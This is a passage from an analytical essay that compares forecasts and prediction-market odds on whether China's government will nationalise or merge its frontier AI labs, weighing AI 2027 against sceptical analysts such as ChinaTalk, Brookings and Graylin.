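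The best evidence against the steering forecast would be Beijing taking over a cooperative lab in peacetime, with none of the essay's five conditions present. A takeover after a war or a grave accident would fit the forecast.

### Several different races

ChinaTalk's debate of early 2025 was about what China wanted to do, not whether it could succeed. Its anonymous author judged that the sceptic had won. The author objected to treating China as a single racer, because some founders dreamed of AGI, officials wanted practical results, and investors kept changing their minds.

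The argument rested partly on spending. Alibaba had just promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. These figures show that China was being outspent, but a poorer country might want AGI just as much. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's rivals merge because China has less to spend.

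Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical products. Alibaba stores its models using less precise numbers, which can halve the memory they need. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps. Brookings treats DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive, who talk about AGI, as exceptions. Merging the labs would do little for these companies' aims, which depend on phone makers, car makers and robot companies finding uses for the models.

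Graylin, in a 2026 Asia Society article, stresses that the labs make money in different ways. Z.ai earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. MiniMax earns roughly 70% from selling online access abroad, so it could lose much of its revenue if foreign customers avoided a state-owned lab. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from more than a year. If he is right, China has less need for a measure as desperate as absorbing the labs to catch up.

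He also writes that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. This is good evidence that Beijing hadn't directed the work. But a leader who learned about AGI in the same way would probably want much closer control afterwards.

Graylin concedes that the state can direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake. AGI would almost certainly be such an interest once leaders believed in it. He describes today's competitive industry well, but his description doesn't show what Beijing would do if its beliefs changed. The same is true of Brookings. The clearest evidence against their view would be Beijing announcing a national project with AGI as its stated aim, a target date and first claim on the country's chips.

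### What people are willing to bet

Numerical forecasts about China are rare, and few people take part in them. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the statement "CCP nationalizes AI Research". Traders gave it a 9% chance in March 2026. Only 61 people had traded in the whole market, which also covers several predictions about American AI. Its creator didn't define nationalising, so it is unclear whether an order to share research would have counted. With less than a month left, even 9% looks high.

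Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* asks whether China's top leaders will have come to believe in AGI before 2027. It stood at 40% in December 2025, with ten traders. At least three of five things must happen:

- A central plan sets an AGI goal with a rough date.
- Members of the Politburo Standing Committee speak of AGI as likely and transformative on at least three occasions.
- The central government creates a national AGI programme or body.
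- An official document proposes specific measures against AGI's gravest risks.
- The state mobilises major resources for AGI, for example by nationalising a leading lab.

The safety framework of September 2026 might satisfy the fourth condition. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI without a date, Xi didn't predict it in his July speech, and no national programme or AGI fund of the required size has become public. The market should therefore resolve to no. That wouldn't prove China's leaders are sceptical, because a secret programme would not count.

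Other questions combine China and the United States. In July 2025, seven traders in Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* put the chance of such a project at 48% by 2027 and 77% by 2030. A forced merger of labs in either country would count, but so would a single American project costing $10 billion.

Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on its question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...* gave a 12% chance that the group will belong to a nationalised organisation. In October 2025, the forecast on another Metaculus question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), was a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" for at least one frontier company. Only three people had answered the second question, and its focus on "soft" nationalization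 probably explains much of the difference.

Most forecasting questions about nationalisation concern American or other Western labs. As of February 2025, Manifold traders gave a top American lab a 42% chance of being nationalised by 2030. A Metaculus question on whether the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 stood at 20% in November 2025, with 80 forecasters. It appears as a related question on a page by the user will_aldred (2024). These odds don't transfer directly to China, because Beijing has more power over companies and so has less need to buy them. There seems to be no widely used question on whether Beijing will take over DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other named lab.

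### The premises behind the forecasts

Four premises account for most of the real disagreement. Not every analyst discusses all four, so some answers in the table are inferences from the rest of the analyst's argument.

| Analysts | Is AGI close? | Will Beijing believe it? | Is informal control enough? | Does pooling help? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, and then it acts quickly | No | Yes, because chips are scarce | Labs merge around one company |
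| Johnson | Not essential | Largely does already | Yes, with new duties | Yes, for data and intellectual property | Private labs with public duties |
| The Cairo Review | Perhaps very close | Possibly | Yes, except in a crisis | Doubtful, because researchers may leave | Private labs under heavy steering |
| ChinaTalk, Brookings, Graylin | Uncertain, or the wrong question | Little sign of it | Yes, for present aims | Little, because competition drives progress | No national AGI project |

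These forecasts differ less on when AGI will arrive than one might expect. In June, The Cairo Review said that AI capable of improving itself might be less than a year away, which is close to what *AI 2027* now forecasts. But the Review still forecast that Beijing would steer the labs rather than merge them, so accepting the November timelines doesn't require accepting the merger.

The sceptics' forecasts depend more on Beijing's beliefs about AGI. If Xi announced that AGI would arrive by 2029, ChinaTalk's forecast would need to be reconsidered, but The Cairo Review's could stay almost unchanged, because Xi could pursue AGI by giving private labs more chips and more instructions.

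The hardest disagreement is about pooling the labs, because party documents can't settle it. If Kokotajlo and colleagues concluded that a private lab with first claim on chips would do as well as a merged one, they would forecast a favoured company with unhappy rivals, like Huawei in the chip industry. The main objection to a merger would be gone if The Cairo Review's author decided that researchers would stay after one.

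A merger like the one in *AI 2027* would require a favourable answer to all four questions. Even someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a merger at only 0.7^4, or about 24%. The total chance of a takeover is higher, since a war or a serious accident could bring one about without any belief in AGI.

### When only the word is in dispute

Suppose Beijing orders DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to share their unreleased models and do their largest training runs at one guarded site, but lets the labs' owners keep their shares. *AI 2027* would class this as nationalisation well under way. Johnson would probably call it state integration, and The Cairo Review would probably call it functional nationalisation. On the five-step scale it is the fourth step, state command, rather than absorption.

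The scenario's merger might not be formal absorption either. A company leads the collective, and the chapters describing the merger don't specify who owns that company. If its private owners kept their votes and could still choose its managers, much of the scenario could happen without the state formally taking over any lab.

Johnson and The Cairo Review also disagree less than their wording suggests. Both expect the labs to keep their owners but lose some freedom. They differ on how far Beijing will go before it worries about damaging the companies, and a better definition of nationalisation wouldn't settle that disagreement.

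Kokotajlo and colleagues disagree with both other forecasts about what happens to the researchers, and agreeing on a definition would not resolve that either. In *AI 2027* the best researchers end up in one organisation, while in the other forecasts an engineer who is unhappy at DeepSeek can still move to Moonshot.
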